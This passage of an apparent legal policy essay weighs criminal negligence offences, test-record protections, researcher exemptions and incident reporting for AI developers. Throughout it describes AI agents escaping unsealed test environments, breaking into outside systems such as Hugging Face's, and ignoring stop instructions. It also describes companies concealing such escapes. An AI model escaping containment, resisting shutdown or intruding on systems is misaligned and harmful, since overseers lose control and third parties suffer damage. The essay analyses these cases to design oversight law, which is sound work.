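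The safest choice for a first offence is to require actual serious harm and leave breaches that hurt nobody to civil penalties or court orders. If the threshold includes a sum of money, it should count damage and lost service but not the cost of investigating. Under the CFAA, a company can reach the $5,000 loss threshold just by hiring investigators.

### How careless the company must be

#### Ordinary negligence

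The US Clean Water Act is the best-known serious federal law that punishes ordinary carelessness. Negligently polluting a river can bring up to a year in prison and a fine of $25,000 a day. In 1994 Edward Hanousek was supervising a rock-quarrying project beside an Alaskan railway when a contractor's digger struck an oil pipeline and spilled heating oil into the Skagway River. Hanousek was off duty at home. He received six months in prison, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that the prosecution did not have to prove gross negligence. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Justice Thomas objected because he worried about exposing ordinary industrial workers to prison for simple mistakes.

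Prosecutors have used this power fairly sparingly. David Uhlmann, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, reviewed federal pollution prosecutions from 2005 to 2010 and found an aggravating factor, such as serious harm, deception or repeated violations, in nearly all of them. This restraint helps explain why the law has been tolerable, but it leaves people who make small mistakes dependent on prosecutors' discretion, as security researchers were after 1986. An AI engineer would be worse off, because companies have had only a few years to learn how to contain an agent, compared with more than a century to learn how to avoid hitting an oil pipe.

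#### Gross negligence

English manslaughter law requires a much worse failure. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist did not notice for several minutes that a patient's breathing tube had come loose, and the patient died. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because a jury could find his conduct so bad that it deserved criminal punishment.

A later case exposes a serious weakness in this legal test as a model for an AI offence. In 2012 the optometrist Honey Rose failed to examine the back of a young boy's eyes properly. A proper examination would have revealed swelling, a sign of the fluid build-up that killed him five months later. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction. It held that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had done her job. On that reasoning, an AI company that skipped a test could argue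 that it didn't know what the test would have shown, so a statute has to rule out that defence expressly.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applied a gross negligence test to organisations. Prosecutors must show that the way senior management organised the work was a substantial part of the failure. The government had expected 10 to 13 prosecutions a year, but courts convicted only about 25 organisations in the first ten years, most of them small or medium-sized. The first organisation convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, had eight employees and was fined £385,000 after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. A prosecution of a large hospital trust failed in 2016 for lack of evidence.

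Australia's workplace manslaughter offences, most of which states adopted from 2017 onwards, have a similar record. Queensland's first conviction came in 2020, when a court fined Brisbane Auto Recycling A$3 million after a reversing forklift killed a worker. Victoria's offence, which took effect in July 2020, requires conduct that falls far short of reasonable care and carries a high risk of death or serious harm. The first fine under it came in February 2024, when a court fined a company A$1.3 million after its sole director, driving a forklift, killed a worker.

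Small companies are much easier to convict because the person who made the decision was often at the scene of the accident. In a laboratory with thousands of employees, responsibility for a test environment may be spread over six teams. The record therefore gives little support to the fear that gross negligence offences lead to a very large number of prosecutions, and more to the worry that the largest companies escape conviction.

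#### Recklessness

A recklessness standard, the Model Penal Code's default, best protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also protects companies that never looked for risks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) tries to solve this with an Australian theory called systems intentionality, which finds a company's state of mind in its policies and practices. Under this theory, a company with a poor safety culture and no process for testing its products would count as reckless. But recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and inferring awareness from the fact that a company never tried to find out stretches the term considerably.

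The same company could be directly liable for gross negligence, and a prosecutor would not have to show what anyone there was thinking. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) suggests that failing to run even minimal checks on an AI system, such as testing it on unfamiliar data, is arguably evidence of a gross departure from the norms of the field.

#### Punishing dishonesty instead

Britain's law commissions rejected a negligence offence for self-driving cars. They proposed leaving most failures to a regulator that could order improvements and recalls and impose fines, and reserving criminal charges for companies that hid or misstated safety information. They stressed that this was "different from criminalising negligence". Parliament adopted much of the plan in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with heavier penalties if the offence leads to death or serious injury.

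This is the strongest alternative to a negligence offence, because a company that tests and tells the truth has little to fear from it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for civil claims against developers but concedes that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks. He concludes that relying only on liability after the event is in some respects perverse, and that government or independent experts must check developers' work in advance.

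A dishonesty offence depends on such a regulator, though. A carmaker needs approval before its vehicle can drive itself on British roads, so it has to give the authorities information, which could be false. An AI laboratory in the United States needs no approval to run an agent. If nobody requires a company to test or report, it can remain ignorant without lying to anyone. Congress would do better to create the regulator first, but if it won't, a narrow negligence offence is more useful than a dishonesty offence when companies have no duty to disclose anything.

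### Who answers for it

American law already allows executives to be convicted for their company's violations. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo firm that repackaged drugs and shipped some with false labels. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted him. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four because he had a responsible share in the business that broke the law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the court applied this standard to the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. He could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent or correct it.

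One attraction of the doctrine for AI safety is that liability depends on authority, so an executive gains nothing by refusing to read the evaluators' reports. Its weakness is that people can be convicted without doing anything blameworthy. That was easier to accept when Park's punishment was a $250 fine. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company that caused a large salmonella outbreak, though they said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. An offence that could send an executive to prison for years should require some awareness of the danger.

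The greater risk for testers is that blame falls on the most junior people involved. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Arizona. A county attorney cleared Uber of criminal wrongdoing, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Patty the Pedestrian vs. Sandy the Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, in what VentureBeat's *When AI hurts people, who is held responsible* described as a likely landmark case. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, but federal accident investigators also criticised Uber's poor safety culture, and the company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during tests.

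After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP pleaded guilty to several crimes and agreed to pay $4 billion. Prosecutors charged the two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter, then dropped those charges. One pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence, and a jury acquitted the other. No senior executive faced charges over the decisions that led to the explosion.

Like Vasquez, an evaluator who leaves an agent running overnight is the last person who could have stopped it, and her name is on the log. The British corporate manslaughter offence does not apply to individuals, and Victoria's excludes employees who are not officers. Both are good models for an AI negligence offence. An engineer who deliberately unseals a test environment may deserve punishment, but the hacking laws already cover someone who means the agent to break in.

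If only companies can be charged, a rich laboratory may treat a fine as one more expense. Extending the offence to senior officers who consciously disregarded the risk would deal with the worst cases. An officer who asked for tests and acted on the results would still have a good defence.

### Who enforces it

Poor readings of a vague statute did the most damage when nobody senior had to approve them. The MBTA silenced three students without a prosecutor's involvement, and the government abandoned its theory against McDanel only after he had served his sentence. England requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions for a corporate manslaughter charge, and the US hate crimes law requires written certification from the attorney general or a delegate. Both requirements are statutory, so they bind prosecutors in a way that the CFAA charging policy does not.

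Requiring the attorney general's consent also concentrates power in someone who might protect a laboratory that is close to the White House or pursue one that has criticised it. Publishing the number of cases that investigators refer and the attorney general refuses would expose some of this. Congress would also have to decide whether states could pass their own versions of the offence, since a federal consent rule would not restrain state prosecutors.

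Victims need a way to recover their losses, but a separate civil law can provide it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary describes one under which federal and state attorneys general and private parties could sue. The criminal statute should state that the offence creates no private claim, because under the CFAA every expansion of the crime also gave companies more grounds to sue researchers. American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as automatic proof of negligence, so the statute should also say that a breach does not have that effect in a civil case.

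If the offence expired after a fixed term, Congress would have to reconsider it, and its supporters would have to show that it works. The CFAA has no expiry date, and researchers have spent decades asking for an exemption. The DMCA's exemptions come up for review every three years, which is tiresome for researchers, who must keep asking for protection, but the 2021 review removed a bad condition. Companies could not escape liability by waiting for the offence to lapse, because under federal law a temporary criminal statute still applies to conduct that took place while it was in force.

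### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's own and comes from no bill. It leaves out penalties, research exemptions and the use of test records.

> 1. A company that runs or releases an AI agent commits an offence if its gross failure in a duty under subsection 2 causes serious harm.
> 2. The company must take reasonable steps to (a) test the agent for the ability to break into computers or endanger life before releasing it or giving it ordinary work; (b) deal with any serious danger it finds before that release or work; (c) keep the agent within systems it has permission to use, while the company controls it; and (d) detect any escape and stop the agent.
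> 3. A failure is gross if it falls far below the care of a reasonable company, given the purpose of the work and what the industry knew at the time. A company that skipped a test may not rely on its ignorance of what the test would have shown.
> 4. The jury may consider any official standard in force when the company acted but is not bound by it.
> 5. Serious harm means death, serious injury, the loss of an essential service for a day or more, or at least $10 million in damage and lost service, excluding the cost of investigation.
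> 6. This section applies to a company that, with its affiliates, spent at least $500 million on developing AI models in the previous year.
> 7. A senior officer commits the offence if he or she could have prevented the failure and consciously disregarded the risk. No other individual commits it.
> 8. A prosecution requires the attorney general's written consent. This section creates no private claim and expires after five years.

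A company does not have to meet duty (a) before it runs the agent in a test, for the same reason that SB 1047 exempted reasonable evaluation. The duties to contain the agent and stop it already apply during the test.

Suppose that in Case B, the escaped agent disables a hospital's systems for two days. In Case C, the company's testers report that an agent ignores instructions to stop, the company releases it anyway, and a customer's copy does the same damage. Changing only the fault required in subsection 1 gives these results for the company:

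| Fault required | Case B: the test environment was not sealed | Case C: release after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Probably guilty, even if one engineer overlooked one setting that a careful colleague would have caught | Guilty if a careful company would have waited, even if managers studied the report and made a close call |
| Gross negligence | Guilty if nobody checked the internet connection or managers ignored earlier escapes; probably not guilty over one overlooked setting | Guilty if managers made no real attempt to fix the fault; probably not guilty if they fixed it, tested again and were wrong |
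| Recklessness | Guilty only if someone whose knowledge counts as the company's saw that the environment might be open and carried on | The report is strong proof of awareness, so the case depends mainly on whether the remaining risk was justifiable |

Requiring gross rather than ordinary negligence spares the company in Case B that made one slip. The best reason not to raise the standard further, to recklessness, is that this would spare the company that never checked but give much less protection to the company in Case C, whose testers had found the danger and written it down.

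Like Slabe's offence with a high damage threshold, the clause would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Many supporters of the Hawley–Murphy bill would consider that a fatal defect. Congress could lower the harm threshold without exposing universities or small evaluators, because subsection 6 already excludes them. But prosecutors would then be charging large laboratories over incidents that the laboratories are often the first to discover.

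## Protecting tests, evaluators and disclosures

A test that finds a danger also produces evidence that the company knew about it. In Case C, where a company releases a model after its own testers reported a serious danger, the testers' report would probably be the prosecution's best exhibit. A competitor that never ran the test would have no such report. Whether this discourages companies from testing depends largely on how the law treats that competitor.

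### The cost of testing under two rules

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $1 million on testing an agent before release. The figures in this example are invented. The agent has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flaw left in place has a 20% chance of causing serious harm. If there is a flaw, the test has an 80% chance of finding it. Repairing the flaw costs $10 million and cuts the chance of harm to 4%. A conviction would cost the company $500 million in fines and lost business.

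Under a "knew" rule, prosecutors must prove that the company was aware of the danger. Under a "knew or should have known" rule, which some accounts attribute to the Hawley–Murphy bill, they can also convict a company that ought to have found it. Assume these chances of conviction once serious harm has occurred:

| What the company did | "Knew" | "Knew or should have known" |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | 0% | 60% |
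| Tested but missed the flaw | 0% | 10% |
| Found the flaw and repaired it, but harm followed anyway | 10% | 10% |
| Found the flaw and released the agent unrepaired | 90% | 90% |

Under the second rule, a company that never tests has an expected conviction cost of 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.60 × $500 million = $6 million. For a company that tests and repairs, the flaws it finds add 0.08 × 0.04 × 0.10 × $500 million = $160,000, and the flaws it misses add 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.10 × $500 million = $200,000. It also pays $1 million for the test and, on average, $800,000 for repairs. The totals are:

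| Policy | "Knew" | "Knew or should have known" |
|---|---|---|
| Never test | $0 | $6.00 million |
| Test and repair | $1.96 million | $2.16 million |
| Test and ignore the result | $8.20 million | $8.40 million |

Under the "knew" rule, the company saves almost $2 million by staying ignorant, although testing and repairing would cut the chance of serious harm from 2% to 0.72%. Under the "should have known" rule, it saves $3.84 million by testing. Real companies also test to please customers and improve their products, so a "knew" rule would mostly discourage tests that a company can skip without anyone noticing.

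Even under a negligence rule, a company can be better off not testing its systems, because prosecutors may struggle to convict it without revealing test records. With these figures, that happens when the chance of convicting a company that never tested falls below about 22%.

Testing can also cost a company more than not testing if repairs work badly and juries hold the test report against it. Suppose a repair cuts the chance of harm only from 20% to 15%, and juries convict 90% of the time because the company had written the danger down. Testing and repairing then costs $7.4 million, against $6 million for never testing. The company could avoid most of that cost by not releasing the agent, but it would lose the revenue. AI developers could realistically face this problem because they often can't remove a dangerous behaviour completely.

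### Duties and credit

A duty to test makes ignorance a greater legal risk for developers, because a missing test is easy to prove. Arnold supported such a duty for another reason in a 2023 statement to the Senate, which was that courts may treat harm from an unexpected ability as unforeseeable and impose no liability. Arnold also recommended matching duties to whether the harm can be undone. Developers would then have to check before release whether a system could attack a power grid, but could handle more easily corrected faults through monitoring and quick repairs.

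The weakness is that a company can choose an easy test, such as giving an agent an hour to escape when customers will run it for a week. A duty to take "reasonable steps" to test lets a jury consider whether the test was too easy, but only after an accident. In Case C, the duty doesn't obscure the company's fault, because the company tested and then failed to deal with what it found.

Giving companies credit for testing reduces the legal risk of finding a flaw. The US sentencing guidelines reduce a company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme, unless the company unreasonably delayed reporting the offence. But this reduction comes after conviction, so it does little for a company worried about being convicted at all. Texas's civil AI law goes further by protecting a company from liability for violations it discovers through its own tests.

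A legislature should give a company credit for what it did with its test results. If testing alone earned credit, the company in Case C could present 400 careful test reports and ask for leniency, even though it had ignored the most alarming one.

### Keeping test records from the jury

American road safety law contains a stronger protection. Congress wanted states to survey dangerous roads so that it could pay for repairs, but the states feared that injured drivers would use the surveys against them. Since 1987, a federal statute has kept such surveys out of evidence in suits for damages.

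In July 1996 Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a collision at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already asked for federal money to make the intersection safer, and received approval three weeks after her death. Her husband sued and asked for the county's accident records. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the statute that protects information an agency gathered for the federal safety programme, but read it narrowly. The statute does not protect accident reports that the sheriff had collected for ordinary police work and still held.

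A similar distinction would suit AI testing. A statute would protect the red team's discussions, risk ratings and recommendations, which resemble the road survey, but not the log of an agent breaking into a hospital's computers, which resembles the police report. If the statute protected the log too, a company could keep the record of a break-in secret by labelling the run a test.

Protecting even the discussions could hide the misconduct in Case C, because the testers' report may be the only proof that managers knew. The road statute avoids part of this problem by applying only to suits for damages. In 2005 Congress tried another solution for hospitals, which lets staff analyse medical errors in confidence through patient safety organisations but allows a judge to release the analysis for use in a criminal case. The judge must first read it in private and find that it contains evidence of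 a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

In Case C, a judge would probably release the report under that rule. But the rule would give testers little certainty, because the most alarming reports are the most likely to be released. A better rule would admit the report as evidence but limit what jurors may conclude from it. Jurors could consider whether managers responded sensibly to the danger, but could not treat the decision to look for dangers, or the number found, as a sign of carelessness.

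### Why a testing privilege would be a mistake

The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that what employees tell a company's lawyers so the lawyers can give legal advice is privileged, but the underlying facts are not. A laboratory might therefore have its lawyers commission the red-teaming.

Having lawyers direct AI evaluations would often fail to protect the results from disclosure in a lawsuit. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers direct an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned much the same work without a lawsuit. AI developers also need evaluations to build and release their products, so a court would probably treat most evaluations as ordinary business records.

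Trying to keep an investigation legally privileged can damage safety work even when the privilege holds. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often limited who could see an investigator's report, discouraged written recommendations, and sometimes told the investigator not to write a report. In an AI laboratory, the engineers who have to fix the model would be among those who lost access.

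A new privilege for testing would be more reliable, which makes it more dangerous because managers in Case C could read a warning, release the model and keep the warning secret. Oregon created a similar privilege for companies' environmental audits in 1993, and many other states adopted a privilege or immunity of this kind. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the secrecy. In 1995 it offered lower penalties to companies that found a violation themselves, reported it promptly and corrected it, but not to repeat offenders or those whose violations caused serious harm.

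*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which companies used that offer and found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently inspected or penalised them. So leniency seems to work best when a company has reason to think the regulator might find the violation anyway. That is a serious problem for AI, because the only record of an escape may be in the developer's own logs.

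### Case A with a research exemption

The spending threshold in the negligence offence drafted earlier excludes independent researchers and small evaluators, but they still risk liability under the CFAA. Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack requires a lack of authorization, which protects someone hired to test a system but not the researcher in Case A, who tests a deployed model without permission.

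People who test AI systems need an exemption inside the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's definition of unauthorized access. The exemption should expressly cover good-faith searches for security flaws and also, unlike the Justice Department's policy, for dangerous behaviour in an AI system. If a tester produces some evidence of good faith, the prosecution should have to disprove good faith beyond a reasonable doubt.

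Suppose she types a series of prompts and the model returns parts of two strangers' conversations. She stops, saves the prompts, blacks out the names and writes to the developer eight days later, asking whether it pays for reports. The exemption should protect her. Prosecutors would no longer need to work out whether the conversations came from a live database or the model's training data.

She would lose the exemption if she then ran a script to collect 80,000 conversations, searched for a celebrity's messages, or threatened to publish unless the developer paid. Belgium and Portugal set stricter conditions on deadlines and rewards, but reporting late or politely asking about a bounty does no harm that criminal law needs to punish.

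If the developer writes to the tester and tells her to stop, a reasonable compromise is to let her finish confirming and reporting the flaw she has found, but not start looking for others. Ending the exemption entirely would let any company cancel the law's protection for a critic, while giving the letter no effect would let a stranger keep probing a live service for months over its owner's objections.

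The exemption would also block most civil claims under the CFAA, but the developer could still sue the tester for breach of contract or close her account. State prosecutors could charge her under state hacking laws unless Congress overrode those laws for exempt research. For tests that produce illegal images of children, a scheme like Britain's, which lets ministers authorise particular testers, is safer than an exemption that anyone can claim.

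A further sentence should state that the law does not require developers to block authorised research, as disclose.io asks in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. This would have little downside, because developers could still refuse any request they consider dangerous. It would only stop them from using the law as an excuse to refuse everyone.

### Case B and the limits of protection

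Case B, where an agent with lowered safeguards escapes from an unsealed test environment, is different because the test itself hurts somebody. Dangerous tests deserve protection because developers learn from them, but developers can learn the same things in a sealed environment. The law should therefore excuse the team for lowering the safeguards, but not for failing to contain the agent.

One overlooked setting shouldn't cost the company its protection if the team had checked the environment and stopped the agent promptly. The company should lose protection if any of the following is true:

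- Nobody checked whether the agent could reach outside systems.
- Someone received an alert that it had escaped and let it continue.
- It escaped by a route that the company already knew about and hadn't closed.
- Staff hid the escape or destroyed the logs.

The third condition would probably matter most for OpenAI, which reportedly missed or failed to act on several signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An engineer's message describing the route would prove that the company knew of it, but a sign that nobody understood would not.

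Any deadline for reporting an escape should run from the day the company discovers it, not the day it happened. Otherwise a company that searched its old evaluation records, as Anthropic did, might discover an escape after the deadline had already passed.

### What aviation offers a pilot who reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the country had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

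The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such incidents in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned.

A regulation stops the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. The FAA can still use other evidence to find that a pilot broke the rules. But it won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported the incident to NASA within ten days, if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

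The programme has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if an independent body receives the report and the conditions are clear. The total doesn't prove how many accidents the programme prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since 1976.

Controllers or radar may catch a pilot's error anyway, so filing a report is an easy way for the pilot to guard against punishment. But an AI developer whose agent briefly entered a stranger's server may reasonably expect that nobody will find out. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) says AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Leniency alone is unlikely to persuade developers to come forward,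 so the law also needs a duty to report, with a penalty for hiding an escape.

The other difference is that aviation's protection does not cover crimes. European aviation law similarly withdraws protection for "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk". If Congress made gross carelessness with AI agents a crime, a programme with the same limits would exclude the worst escapes. It would still collect near misses and ordinary slips, which are most of what engineers need to learn from. For the worst escapes, the law could protect the company's report without excusing the conduct, by letting prosecutors use the logs but not the report.

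### The White House changes its advice

At a private meeting on 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force urged federal agencies to limit reporting companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). An unnamed official told Eastland that existing standards might be outdated and have a "chilling effect" on information sharing. A month earlier, the task force had warned AI developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

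Press accounts differ on who would benefit. Eastland describes the change as an incentive for AI companies. Reuters, citing an administration spokesperson, says the task force discussed relief for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, and treated incident reporting by AI developers as a separate topic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a think-tank newsletter, says the relief was for companies that are affected by AI-driven attacks and voluntarily report in good faith.

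The case for protecting Hugging Face, the victim of an attack, is much stronger than the case for protecting OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. A victim that reports promptly helps others defend themselves and has usually harmed nobody, although it may have been careless with its customers' data. Any relief for a developer should depend on how carefully it ran the agent and what it did after the agent escaped.

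The advice also gives companies very little to rely on. None of these accounts mentions criminal liability, and advice to federal agencies doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that Reuters described a discussion of possible approaches, not a new legal protection. Like the Justice Department's charging policy, the advice can change quickly, and it changed within a month.

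The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from liability when they exchange technical warnings about cyberattacks under its rules, but it is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). The Act protects the exchange of warnings, so it would not excuse carelessness that let an AI agent escape.

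Relief can also go too far. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* to some senators' proposal to limit both technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them. Its concern is fair, because a company with nothing to fear from regulators has less reason to prevent incidents. Leniency that depends on a prompt and truthful report avoids much of this problem.

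### Uber and the decision to hide a breach

Prosecutors charged Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, over what he did after a data breach, although his 2022 conviction is often told as a warning to security chiefs who suffer one. In November 2016 he testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating an earlier breach at Uber. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say that they had stolen more data. Telling the FTC would have meant admitting to a second breach while it was still investigating the first.

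Uber paid the hackers and kept quiet for a year, until new managers disclosed the theft. Prosecutors said the concealment affected others too, because the same hackers later attacked the training company Lynda.com. Sullivan received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine for obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting the concealment and cooperating.

A criminal penalty for hiding a breach gives companies a reason to disclose it, but a penalty for the breach itself gives them a reason to hide it. If negligently allowing an escape were a crime, a laboratory that reported one might be reporting its own offence. American companies have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, so Congress could compel the report, and prosecutors could use it as evidence unless Congress forbade that.

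Staff could also commit the offence of concealing a felony, which applies to anyone who knows of a federal felony, fails to report it and takes an active step to hide it. If careless AI testing became a felony, an engineer who deleted a paragraph from an incident report at her manager's request might commit this offence, even if the statute exempted engineers from the negligence charge. That risk gives her a good reason to refuse, but she also needs someone she can safely report to.

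### Talking to evaluators

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such conversations. In October 2026 the company confirmed it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

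Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

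The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs to protect its trade secrets, and an employee can share too much with an evaluator while sincerely trying to help. But the dispute could make other employees cautious even if OpenAI acted fairly, because they don't know what the three did wrong. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

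Existing whistleblower laws cover this situation badly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that these laws ordinarily protect people who report lawbreaking, and that many of the dangers that worry AI staff aren't illegal. It describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

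Federal trade-secret law protects an employee who reports a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not one who tells an evaluator. California's SB 53 covers reports of some dangers that are not illegal, but it protects only employees who work on serious safety risks, and it does not protect reports to outside evaluators. It may therefore not help someone in the position Korbak describes. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect reports about a failure to deal with a serious danger even if no one had broken the law. The bill does not appear to have passed by December 2026.

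Evaluators need protection as well. A company can end an evaluator's access without dismissing anyone, and an evaluator that expects this may soften its findings. If employees and evaluators can compare information in confidence, managers will also find it harder to mislead the evaluators.

### Illustrative protective clauses

These clauses continue the author's illustrative offence. Clause 11 would amend the CFAA.

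> 9. The jury may not treat a company's testing of an agent, or the number of dangers it found, as evidence of carelessness. The jury may consider what the company did about those dangers.
> 10. If a company produces evidence that it took reasonable steps to deal with a danger it had found, a judge must hold a hearing before trial and dismiss any charge based on that danger unless a jury could find that the steps fell far below reasonable care.
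> 11. Good-faith research does not count as access without authorization, or in excess of it, under this Act or any state law. Good-faith research means searching solely for security flaws or dangerous behaviour in an AI system, taking no more data than is needed to show the problem, avoiding foreseeable harm, and reporting the problem within a reasonable time to someone able to fix it. Demanding payment for silence ends this protection.
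> 12. Nothing in this Act requires a developer to block research that clause 11 covers or that the owner of the tested system has authorized.
> 13. A company must report an agent's escape to an independent safety body within 72 hours of discovering it. Prosecutors may not use a truthful report as evidence against the company or the report's author, but may use logs and other records. Deliberately hiding an escape is an offence.
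> 14. A company may not punish an employee, contractor or evaluator for confidentially telling the safety body, Congress or an evaluator working for the company about what they reasonably believe is a serious danger, even if the danger is not unlawful.

| Clause | What it costs |
|---|---|
| 9. Limit on inferences | Jurors may find the instruction hard to follow, and a company that found fifty serious dangers may really have been careless |
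| 10. Early hearing | The defence sees much of the prosecution's case in advance, and trials start later |
| 11. Research exemption | Owners can't forbid a first test by a stranger, some thieves will claim to be researchers, and states lose some control over their hacking laws |
| 12. No duty to block | Developers may accept false claims of permission more easily |
| 13. Incident reports | Prosecutors lose the clearest account of what happened, and the safety body needs staff who can understand it |
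| 14. Protected channels | Companies find it harder to discipline people who share secrets carelessly, and the safety body has to sort through mistaken warnings |

Clause 10 lets a criminal defendant ask a judge to rule on the strength of the evidence before trial, which American procedure usually doesn't allow. In Case C, a company that tried to fix the reported fault, tested the model again and wrongly concluded that the fix had worked could end the case before trial. A company that released the model without a real attempt at a repair would go to trial, and the jury would read the testers' report.

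Clauses 9 and 10 would matter most where repairs work badly. In the earlier calculation, when a repair cut the chance of harm only to 15%, testing and repairing cost a total of $7.4 million, more than the $6 million cost of never testing, because juries convicted 90% of the time. If the clauses lowered that rate to 30%, the total would fall to $3.8 million. Some companies that deserved to be convicted would also escape conviction.
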